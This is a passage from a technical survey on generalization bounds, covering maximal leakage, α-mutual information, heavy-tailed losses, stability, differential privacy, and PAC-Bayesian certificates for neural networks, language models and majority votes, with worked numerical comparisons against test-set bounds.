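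*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) improves the inequality behind the tail bound. It replaces P(ı(W, Z) ≥ γ) with the average of max(0, 1 − exp(γ − ı(W, Z))), so a pair barely above the threshold contributes almost 0 instead of 1. For the noisy network at δ = 10⁻⁶, this lowers the threshold by less than one nat.

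### Maximal leakage and its relatives

Maximal leakage began as a measure of security. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing W can raise an adversary's chance of guessing some function of the data. With finitely many samples and hypotheses,

ℒ = log Σ_w max_z P(w|z),

where z ranges over the samples that can occur. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage*, introduced the resulting generalization bound. Its proof takes two steps. For each hypothesis w, replace P(w|z) by its maximum over z. What remains is the probability that a fixed hypothesis has a large gap, which is at most 2exp(−nε²/(2σ²)). Summing over w gives

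P(|gen(W, Z)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(ℒ − nε²/(2σ²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the sample size used at the start. Hellström and Durisi's derivation, which uses the information density, adds a second log(2/δ), which raises the sample sizes from 680 to 870 examples and from 1,230 to 1,950. Liu and colleagues recover the original bound exactly.

The α-mutual information connects leakage to ordinary mutual information. For α > 1,

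I_α = (α/(α − 1)) log E_W[(E_Z[exp(α ı(W, Z))])^(1/α)],

where W and Z are drawn independently. It approaches I(W; Z) as α falls to 1 and ℒ as α grows. Using Hölder's inequality in place of the maximum gives

|gen(W, Z)| ≤ √((2σ²/n)(I_α + log 2 + (α/(α − 1)) log(1/δ))).

This is a high-probability bound for every fixed α above 1, but the coefficient of the logarithm grows without limit as α approaches 1. With I_α = 10 nats and δ = 10⁻⁶, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires 1,900 examples for α = 2 and 8,100 for α = 1.1. At α = 1 the bound is vacuous, which is consistent with the lower bound of Bassily and colleagues.

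The extreme case is max-information, the largest value the information density can take. It is at least as large as the leakage ℒ, because ℒ takes the worst case only over samples and averages over hypotheses.

Giving every measure 10 nats, as the first table does, therefore makes the bounds with larger measures look better than they are. A fair comparison computes every measure for the same learner. For the learner that picks the best of 1,000 coins half of the time and a random coin otherwise, the mutual information is 2.8 nats and the leakage is 6.2. Over 100 days at δ = 0.05, the leakage bound is 0.22 and the mutual-information bound is 0.55, so the leakage bound is much tighter even though leakage is the larger measure. For learner A with n = 100, the mutual information is 10.2 nats, I₂ is about 1,009, the leakage is 1,013 and the max-information is 1,018. The leakage bound is then 2.3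 even at δ = 0.05, where learner A's failures are rare enough for a high-probability bound to ignore. The tail bound, with a threshold just above 0.01, is 0.14. The leakage bound keeps its logarithmic dependence on δ all the way to δ = 0, but this requires ℒ to include failures too rare to matter at the chosen δ.

### Heavy-tailed losses

The bounds so far assume that the loss is sub-Gaussian. Without that assumption, a power of 1/δ can enter a PAC-Bayesian bound even when the information term is harmless. Suppose we know only that the variance of the loss is at most v for every hypothesis. For any prior Q and posterior P, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

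E_P|gen(W, Z)| ≤ √(E_Q[gen(W′, Z)²]) · √(χ²(P‖Q) + 1),

where the chi-squared divergence χ²(P‖Q) equals E_Q[(dP/dQ)²] − 1. The first expectation averages at most v/n over samples, so Markov's inequality bounds the gap by √(v(χ²(P‖Q) + 1)/(nδ)) for all posteriors at once. Hellström and colleagues present a general version by Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj that also covers dependent data, and they count the dependence on 1/δ as its drawback. With a finite q-th moment of the gap, the factor improves to δ^(−1/q), much as higher moments of the information density did.

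The dependence on 1/δ is polynomial because Markov's inequality is applied to a moment of the gap instead of an exponential. Changing the divergence does not by itself cause this, since for sub-Gaussian losses Liu and colleagues prove a PAC-Bayesian bound with a divergence from the power family, which includes chi-squared, and 1/δ appears only inside a logarithm.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues restore the log(1/δ) dependence by truncating the loss, a method from Alquier's doctoral thesis. The method splits a nonnegative loss into min(ℓ, T) and the excess over a threshold T. The truncated loss is bounded, so the usual PAC-Bayesian bounds apply to it with their log(1/δ). The excess adds a fixed amount to the population loss, and a moment bound limits this amount with certainty. If the p-th moment is bounded, the best threshold gives a rate of n^(−(p−1)/p), which is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches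 1/n for large p.

For losses with bounded variance, the new bound is compared with three earlier bounds that are polynomial in 1/δ. The example has a variance of 1, a chi-squared divergence of 200, 10,000 examples and a training loss of 0.025. At δ = 0.025, the best of the earlier bounds limits the population loss to 0.26, and the new one limits it to 0.17. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the same formulas give 38 and 0.21. Part of the gain comes from using relative entropy, which is at most log(1 + χ²), or 5.3 nats in this example.

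The truncated bound limits only how far the population loss can exceed a multiple of the training loss. A single very large loss in the sample can still push the training loss far above the population loss, with a probability that falls only polynomially.

### Uniform stability

Some assumptions about the learner rule out rare failures altogether. A deterministic learner is uniformly stable with parameter κ if replacing any one training example changes its loss on any example by at most κ. For a loss in [0, 1], the replacement then changes the population loss by at most κ and the training loss by at most κ + 1/n, so the gap moves by at most 2κ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality turns such a limit into an exponential tail. The average gap is at most κ, because swapping a training example for a fresh one changes the loss by no more than that. With probability at least 1 − δ,

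gen(W, Z) ≤ κ + (2κ + 1/n)√(n log(1/δ)/2).

For κ = 1/n and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.037 at δ = 0.05 and 0.079 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The learner of Bassily and colleagues is not stable in this sense, because replacing one example can take the sample out of every fixed subset and change the prediction on half of the domain. Its κ is therefore 1, which makes the bound useless. Stability must hold on every sample, even those that almost never occur, whereas mutual information averages over samples.

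### Differential privacy and approximate max-information

Differential privacy plays a similar role for randomized learners. In the pure form that Dziugaite and Roy required of their priors, replacing one example changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^η. Replacing all n examples changes them by a factor of at most e^(nη), so the max-information is at most nη.

That worst case is pessimistic, and approximate max-information improves on it by ignoring a small probability β. It is the smallest k ≥ 0 for which

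P(E) ≤ e^k P′(E) + β

for every event E, with P′ again the probability under independent drawing. Setting β = δ/2 gives |gen(W, Z)| ≤ √((2σ²/n)(k + log(4/δ))). In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and coauthors proved that a purely private learner has k ≤ nη²/2 + η√((n/2) log(2/β)). Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, lower this to

k ≤ nη²/8 + η√((n/2) log(1/β)).

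For n = 10,000, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k falls from 65 to 26 nats, and the bound on the gap falls from 0.059 to 0.039. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the new bound is only 0.052. The same improvement applies to the differentially private priors of Dziugaite and Roy, where it reduces the penalty in this example from 0.0065 to 0.0026. But k grows in proportion to n when η is fixed, so for σ = 1/2 the gap bound never falls below η/4, however large n is. Lampert and colleagues conclude that, at least by this analysis, stronger privacy is a more promising way to tighten the guarantee than more data alone.

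Pure privacy is a severe requirement. Bassily and colleagues show this with point functions, hypotheses that equal 1 at a single point of a domain of size N. A learner that picks at random among the point functions consistent with its sample has at most 2 bits of mutual information between sample and output, but any purely private learner that always outputs a point function needs a number of examples that grows with log N.

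Deep learning usually relies on approximate privacy instead, which allows some slack τ in each comparison of probabilities. This slack sets a minimum for δ. Suppose an algorithm publishes one randomly chosen training example with probability nτ and otherwise publishes nothing. Each example is exposed with probability only τ, so the algorithm is approximately private even with η = 0. On a continuous domain, however, a published example has infinite information density. Lampert and colleagues prove that when β is below nτ, k has no finite bound in terms of n, η, τ and β. With 10,000 examples and τ = 10⁻⁶, approximate privacy therefore cannot provide a guarantee of this kind at δ below 0.01. Above the minimum, their theorem has explicit constants, unlike an earlier result by Ryan Rogers and coauthors.

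Rényi differential privacy avoids the floor by limiting a Rényi divergence of order α between the outputs on neighbouring samples. If that divergence is at most η, then for every β between 0 and 1,

k ≤ n(η + log(1/β)/(α − 1)).

Lampert and colleagues give a second limit, which is smaller when privacy is strong. The limit shown here satisfies the convention for high probability, but it multiplies the logarithm by n, so the resulting generalization bound can still be vacuous.

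They obtain better values for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, a common training method that shortens large gradients and adds Gaussian noise at each step. In the streaming version, each example enters only one batch. With 600 batches of 100 examples and noise whose standard deviation is 50 times the largest allowed gradient length, their formula gives k ≈ 38 nats at δ = 0.05 and 54 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The corresponding gap bounds for these 60,000 examples are 0.019 and 0.024.

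Noise on that scale makes it hard to learn much. In their experiments, Lampert and colleagues therefore use private training only to find a prior, then fit a less noisy posterior on the same data. This adds k to the relative entropy in the PAC-Bayesian bound. On MNIST, with 1.2 million parameters, the bound on the error falls from 0.325 with a data-independent prior to 0.233. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, random guessing would have an error of 0.9. The bound there is 0.757 for a network with 13 million parameters, while the data-independent prior gives a vacuous bound.

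## Which guarantee certificates for trained predictors give

A certificate is the number someone gets by evaluating a generalization bound for a predictor they have trained. "Error at most 1.3%, with 95% confidence" could describe a network that redraws its parameters for every image, one network drawn once, or every network in a class. Four details settle which guarantee it is:

- The predictor covered. It may be a Gibbs predictor, one drawn hypothesis, a majority vote, the posterior mean or a compressed copy of the original model.
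- The source of the probability. The 95% may refer to the sample alone or to the sample and the learner's random draw together.
- Later selection. A PAC-Bayesian bound lets the user pick the posterior after seeing the data. A single-draw bound doesn't let the user pick the seed after seeing the draws.
- The division of δ. Many certificates combine several inequalities, each of which uses up part of the failure probability.

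What a certificate guarantees also depends on the loss it bounds. If a predictor errs on 60% of cases in a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population and on 1% of all others, its average error is only about 4%. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2026) gives both PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds on the loss under the worst reweighting of the subgroups within set limits. If each subgroup's weight may grow up to tenfold, the worst-case error in this example is 30.5%.

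The test-set bound kl(L_T(w)‖L(w)) ≤ log(1/δ)/m, for m held-out examples, is a useful baseline for judging any certificate. It also applies to a Gibbs predictor if the predictor draws a new hypothesis for each test example.

### Networks that redraw their parameters

The early PAC-Bayesian certificates for MNIST, 0.16 to 0.22 in 2017 and 0.0279 in 2021, bound the error of a network whose parameters get fresh random noise for every image. They do not bound the error of the same network without the noise, which is usually the one people want to deploy.

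*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) derives sharper explicit bounds from the binary relative entropy. It also uses implicit differentiation to put the certificate itself into the training objective, and gives a way to optimize bounds on the 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient. Viallard and colleagues had already reported several nonvacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10 in 2021, the lowest at about 0.30, so the 2025 abstract is wrong to present its own as the first.

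*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) addresses the fact that the usual bounds grow with the number of parameters. It compares six models trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images, from a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters to a convolutional network with 4.2 million. For a two-layer network with about 100,000 parameters, a classical bound at δ = 0.05 is 148%, while the new bound is 10.3%. The new bound is 8.8% to 9.4% for the deep convolutional networks.

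These numbers show that a certificate does not have to get worse as networks grow, but tighter bounds exist for MNIST. The convolutional networks have test errors of 0.8% to 1.0%, and a bound computed from the 10,000 test images alone is 1.0% to 1.3%. The 2021 certificate was also much lower than these numbers.

### Networks drawn once

Viallard and colleagues computed single-draw certificates for convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, and for a residual network on CIFAR-10. They trained candidate priors on half the training images. They used the other half to choose the best prior, fit the posterior by minimizing the Rényi bound, and evaluate the certificate. They averaged the results over 400 networks drawn from the posterior. The table shows one setting for each dataset.

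| Dataset | Examples in the bound | Test error | Bound for one drawn network | Bound for the Gibbs predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30,000 | 0.77% | 1.31% | 3.63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30,000 | 10.4% | 10.7% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 29.5% | 30.7% | 37.4% |

The 95% confidence applies to each drawn network separately, not to all 400 at once.

The bound for a single network is lower than the bound for the average because of how Viallard and colleagues allocated δ and computation. Nobody can compute the posterior-averaged training loss of a neural network exactly, so they estimate it from the 400 draws and use half of δ to cover the estimation error.

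The MNIST figures are consistent with the formulas for δ = 0.05 and ten candidate priors. The sampled networks have an average training loss of 0.92%. The sampling inequality only guarantees that the true posterior average is below 3.1%, because it allows each network's loss to be any number between 0 and 1 and doesn't take into account how little the losses vary. The PAC-Bayesian step then raises 3.1% to 3.6%. If the posterior average were known to be 0.92%, the Gibbs bound would be about 1.2%, slightly below the single-draw bound. So the single-draw certificate requires less computation here, but its theorem is not tighter.

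The Rényi divergence in this MNIST setting is 0.0007, so the posterior has hardly moved from the chosen prior. In effect, the first half of the data trained the network and the second half was a validation set for choosing among ten candidates. For ten networks fixed before the second half is used, a test-set bound combined with a union bound gives 1.1% at the same training loss.

The training objective strongly affected the certificate. With a higher learning rate and less noise, networks trained on the log-ratio bound had log ratios of about 7,600 nats and an MNIST certificate of 25%, although their test errors stayed near 1%. Training on the Rényi bound in the same setting gave a certificate of 1.1%.

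### Language models

The best-known certificates for language models are based on compression. The file format is fixed in advance, and a model whose compressed file has K bits gets prior probability 2^(−K). The Occam bound then has a complexity term of K log 2 nats and covers every model in the format at once. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) notes that Lotfi and colleagues obtained nonvacuous certificates for transformer language models in 2024.

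Compressing a model gives a smaller bound on the generalization gap. With a loss in [0, 1] and 10 million independent documents, storing each of GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters in 16 bits gives a bound of about 8, which is meaningless because the gap cannot exceed 1. A model that fits in a 100-kilobyte file has a bound of 0.17. This certificate applies only to the compressed model unless one also bounds the difference between the two models' losses.

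Language models usually have a logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, so theorems that require a bounded loss don't apply directly. Mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary bounds the loss, but the certificate then covers the mixture, not the original model. Neighboring words also depend on each other, so the sample size n has to count documents rather than words, unless the theorem allows for dependence.

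*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of active features in a dictionary that describes the model's internal activity. It measures loss in bits per token and treats a bound as vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from uniform guessing.

| Model | Calibration size | Measured loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
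| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The larger model has the better certificate, but a bound can be nonvacuous here and still be far above the measured loss. A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to choosing uniformly among about 29,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, while the measured loss corresponds to choosing among about 165.

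If the calibration text was not in the model's training data, a test-set bound would be far tighter. Mixing 10% uniform guessing into GPT-2's predictions caps the loss at 18.9 bits and adds at most 0.15 bits to the average. With this mixture, the bound at δ = 0.05 would be about 9.2 bits even if the text amounted to only 200 independent documents of equal length.

Other work certifies smaller adjustments to a model. A prompt is a short string, so the Occam bound applies to it directly. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts can still make the bound vacuous when the prior is uninformative. For example, a uniform prior over 20-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives a complexity term of 216 nats, and with 100 labeled examples the bound on the gap is 1.05. A prior that gives each token of the chosen prompt probability 1/10 on average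 reduces the complexity term to 46 nats and the bound to 0.50. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses the later stage of training in which a program checks the model's answers.

### Majority votes and the factor of 2

A majority vote weighted by the posterior always gives the same answer for the same input. For a given example, let u be the share of the posterior weight on hypotheses that get it wrong. The vote is wrong only if u is at least 1/2, so by Markov's inequality its population loss is at most 2E[u] = 2E_P[L(W)]. Doubling any PAC-Bayesian bound on the posterior average loss therefore gives a bound on the vote's loss. The probability is still over the sample alone, and the user can choose the weights after seeing the data.

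The majority vote's loss is at most twice the posterior-averaged loss, and no smaller factor works in general. Suppose 51 of 101 equally weighted voters err on the same 10% of inputs, and no voter errs elsewhere. The posterior-averaged loss is then 5.05% and the vote's loss is 10%. But if exactly 50 of the 101 voters err on each input, with the errors spread across all the voters, the vote is always right and the factor-2 bound is 99%.

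Bounds that account for how errors overlap are meant to close this gap. The vote errs only when u ≥ 1/2, where 4u² is at least 1, so its loss is at most 4E[u²], four times the probability that two independently drawn voters both err. This helps if voters rarely make the same mistakes. For the forests that Bastian and colleagues trained on MNIST, however, the second-order certificate is 44.8% for a vote with 14.3% test error, and the factor-2 certificate is 47.2% for a vote with 22.4% test error.

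### What a tighter conversion costs

Leblanc and Germain start from an exact identity. Let V be the loss of the vote, a the average loss of the voters on examples the vote gets wrong, and b their average loss on examples it gets right. Then E_P[L(W)] = aV + b(1 − V), so

V = (E_P[L(W)] − b)/(a − b).

The worst case, a = 1/2 and b = 0, gives the factor of 2. A lower limit on a above 1/2 makes the conversion tighter, and the voting weights alone can provide one. With three voters of weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the lightest set that can make the vote err weighs 0.6, so the factor is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. For many voters, finding this set means splitting the weights as evenly as possible, a well-studied problem called number partitioning. The limit on a holds with certainty, so it uses none of δ.

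This also explains the loss of accuracy. The conversion improves as the weights become harder to split evenly. With 90% of the weight on one voter, the factor is 1.11, but the vote then always agrees with that voter. After training, Leblanc and Germain make the weights more uneven by enlarging the largest and removing the smallest, as long as this lowers the certificate.

Their results for MNIST show the trade-off:

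| Method | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-2 bound | 26.9% | 8.0% |
| Partition bound, posterior over single trees | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Partition bound, posterior over whole votes | 31.3% | 4.3% |

The method with the lowest certificate makes about five times as many errors as the one with the highest. Someone who wants to classify digits should use the last vote and certify it with test data.

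Across the 12 datasets Leblanc and Germain tested, the partition bound is at least as good as every other bound. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, it gives a certificate of 23.2%, about half the best competing one of 46.9%. On a dataset of motor measurements, the gain is more than tenfold, 1.4% against 15.3%, although Leblanc and Germain summarize the overall gain as up to a factor of 2. The conversion can contribute at most a factor of 2, so the rest must come from different weights and a different family of posteriors. The test error is within a standard deviation of the best on five of the 12 datasets.

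### Drawing one vote

Bastian and colleagues avoid the conversion by treating each vector of voting weights as a hypothesis. The learner fits a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that add up to 1, and draws one vector from it. The single-draw bound then applies to the resulting vote with no factor of 2, but the user can no longer adjust the weights afterwards.

On MNIST, with 56,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the log-ratio certificate is 16.0% and the test error is 14.8%. The Rényi certificate is 16.6%, and the certificate for redrawing the vote at each prediction is 15.9%. Bastian and colleagues say that certifying a single vote loosens the certificate very little, which is true for MNIST. On Haberman, a dataset of 306 surgical patients, the certificate rises from 42% for a redrawn vote to 51% for a single drawn vote.

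For datasets with more than two classes, Bastian and colleagues split the training data in half, grow a forest on each half, and use the opposite half to weight its trees. The 16.0% certificate bounds the average population loss of the two resulting votes, which is the expected loss of choosing between them by a fair coin toss. For either vote alone, the guarantee is only 32%. The certificates for two-class datasets apply to a single vote, because the voters are simple threshold rules fixed in advance and all the training data are used to weight that vote.

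A useless predictor can also have a low certificate. On Adult, the drawn vote has a certificate of 26.8% and a test error of 24.07% in all ten runs. About 24% of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000, so a vote that always predicts the lower income would have the same error. The second-order method found votes with a test error of 17.0%, but its certificate for them was 53%.

### The posterior mean

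For a neural network, the natural single predictor is the one at the center w̄ of the posterior. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work out exactly what it costs to move the guarantee there. Let J(z) = ℓ(w̄, z) − E_P[ℓ(W, z)] be the change in loss on example z from removing the noise. Then

gen(w̄, Z) = E_P[gen(W, Z)] + (E[J(Z′)] − (1/n) Σᵢ J(Zᵢ)).

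A PAC-Bayesian theorem bounds the first term. The second term is the generalization gap of J. Since w̄ depends on the sample, the bound on this gap has to hold simultaneously for all centers within some radius. Each of the two bounds may fail with probability at most δ/2. The probability in the resulting guarantee is over the sample alone, with no random draw of a hypothesis.

If the loss and the network are smooth, J is at most proportional to the variance of the noise. Less noise therefore shrinks the second term but increases the relative entropy in the first. Both terms vanish as n grows with the other quantities fixed, whereas some earlier conversions leave a constant term that does not vanish.

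So far, this theory describes how the generalization gap behaves more than it provides certificates. For networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, the bounds equal 1 at the true sample size n. Lemire Paquin and colleagues therefore use a much larger n to compare how the bounds change with network width and batch size. They also replace some worst-case quantities with the largest values seen during training, and state that the resulting numbers are not guarantees.

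### Certificates against held-out data

The table compares the certificates that use δ = 0.05 with test-set bounds at the same confidence, computed here from the reported test errors. For the certificates from Viallard and colleagues, δ is the value that fits their MNIST figures.

| Certificate | Examples in the bound | Certified loss | Test loss | Test-set bound (test examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
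| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, MNIST | 60,000 | 8.8–9.4% | 0.8–1.0% | 1.0–1.3% (10,000) |
| Viallard and colleagues, MNIST | 30,000 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% (10,000) |
| Same, Fashion-MNIST | 30,000 | 10.7% | 10.4% | 11.1% (10,000) |
| Same, CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 30.7% | 29.5% | 30.6% (10,000) |
| Bastian and colleagues, MNIST, two votes | 56,000 | 16.0% | 14.8% | 15.5% (14,000) |
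| Same, Adult | 26,000 | 26.8% | 24.1% | 25.4% (6,500) |
| Same, Haberman | 245 | 51% | 27% | 42% (61) |

The training-set certificate is lower than the test-set bound only for Fashion-MNIST, where it uses three times as many examples. For Haberman, the test-set bound computed on 61 held-out patients gives a better guarantee than the training-set bound computed on 245. This is the most surprising result, because the usual argument for training-set bounds is that they help when data is scarce.

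The comparison favors the test set in one respect, since the test examples come on top of the training data. A fairer question is how many of N labeled examples one would have to hold out to match a training-set bound with relative entropy K. If both bounds start from the same observed loss, equating their square-root forms gives

m = N log(1/δ)/(K + log(2√N/δ)).

For N = 10,000, K = 200 and δ = 0.05, m is about 144. Training on all 10,000 examples and using the PAC-Bayesian bound is therefore worthwhile only if the last 144 examples noticeably improve the predictor. Because of the log(2√N) term in the PAC-Bayesian bound, 3,600 held-out examples would match it even at K = 0.

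A training-set bound is most useful when K is a few nats and labels are scarce. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* addresses this setting, seeking certificates for learning from a handful of examples by combining existing models. The bound can also serve as a training objective, whereas a test set used for training is no longer held out. A user who trains with the bound can still hold out other data to certify the result.

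Repeated selection is the other case. Testing k models fixed in advance adds only log k to log(1/δ), or 13.8 nats for a million models. But developers usually look at one score before building the next model. If they learn only whether each of 1,000 submissions beat the previous best, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and a union bound over them adds 693 nats. With 10,000 test examples, the gap is then guaranteed to be at most 0.19. A PAC-Bayesian bound with K = 200 on 10,000 training examples guarantees a gap of at most 0.10, however many posteriors the developers have tried.
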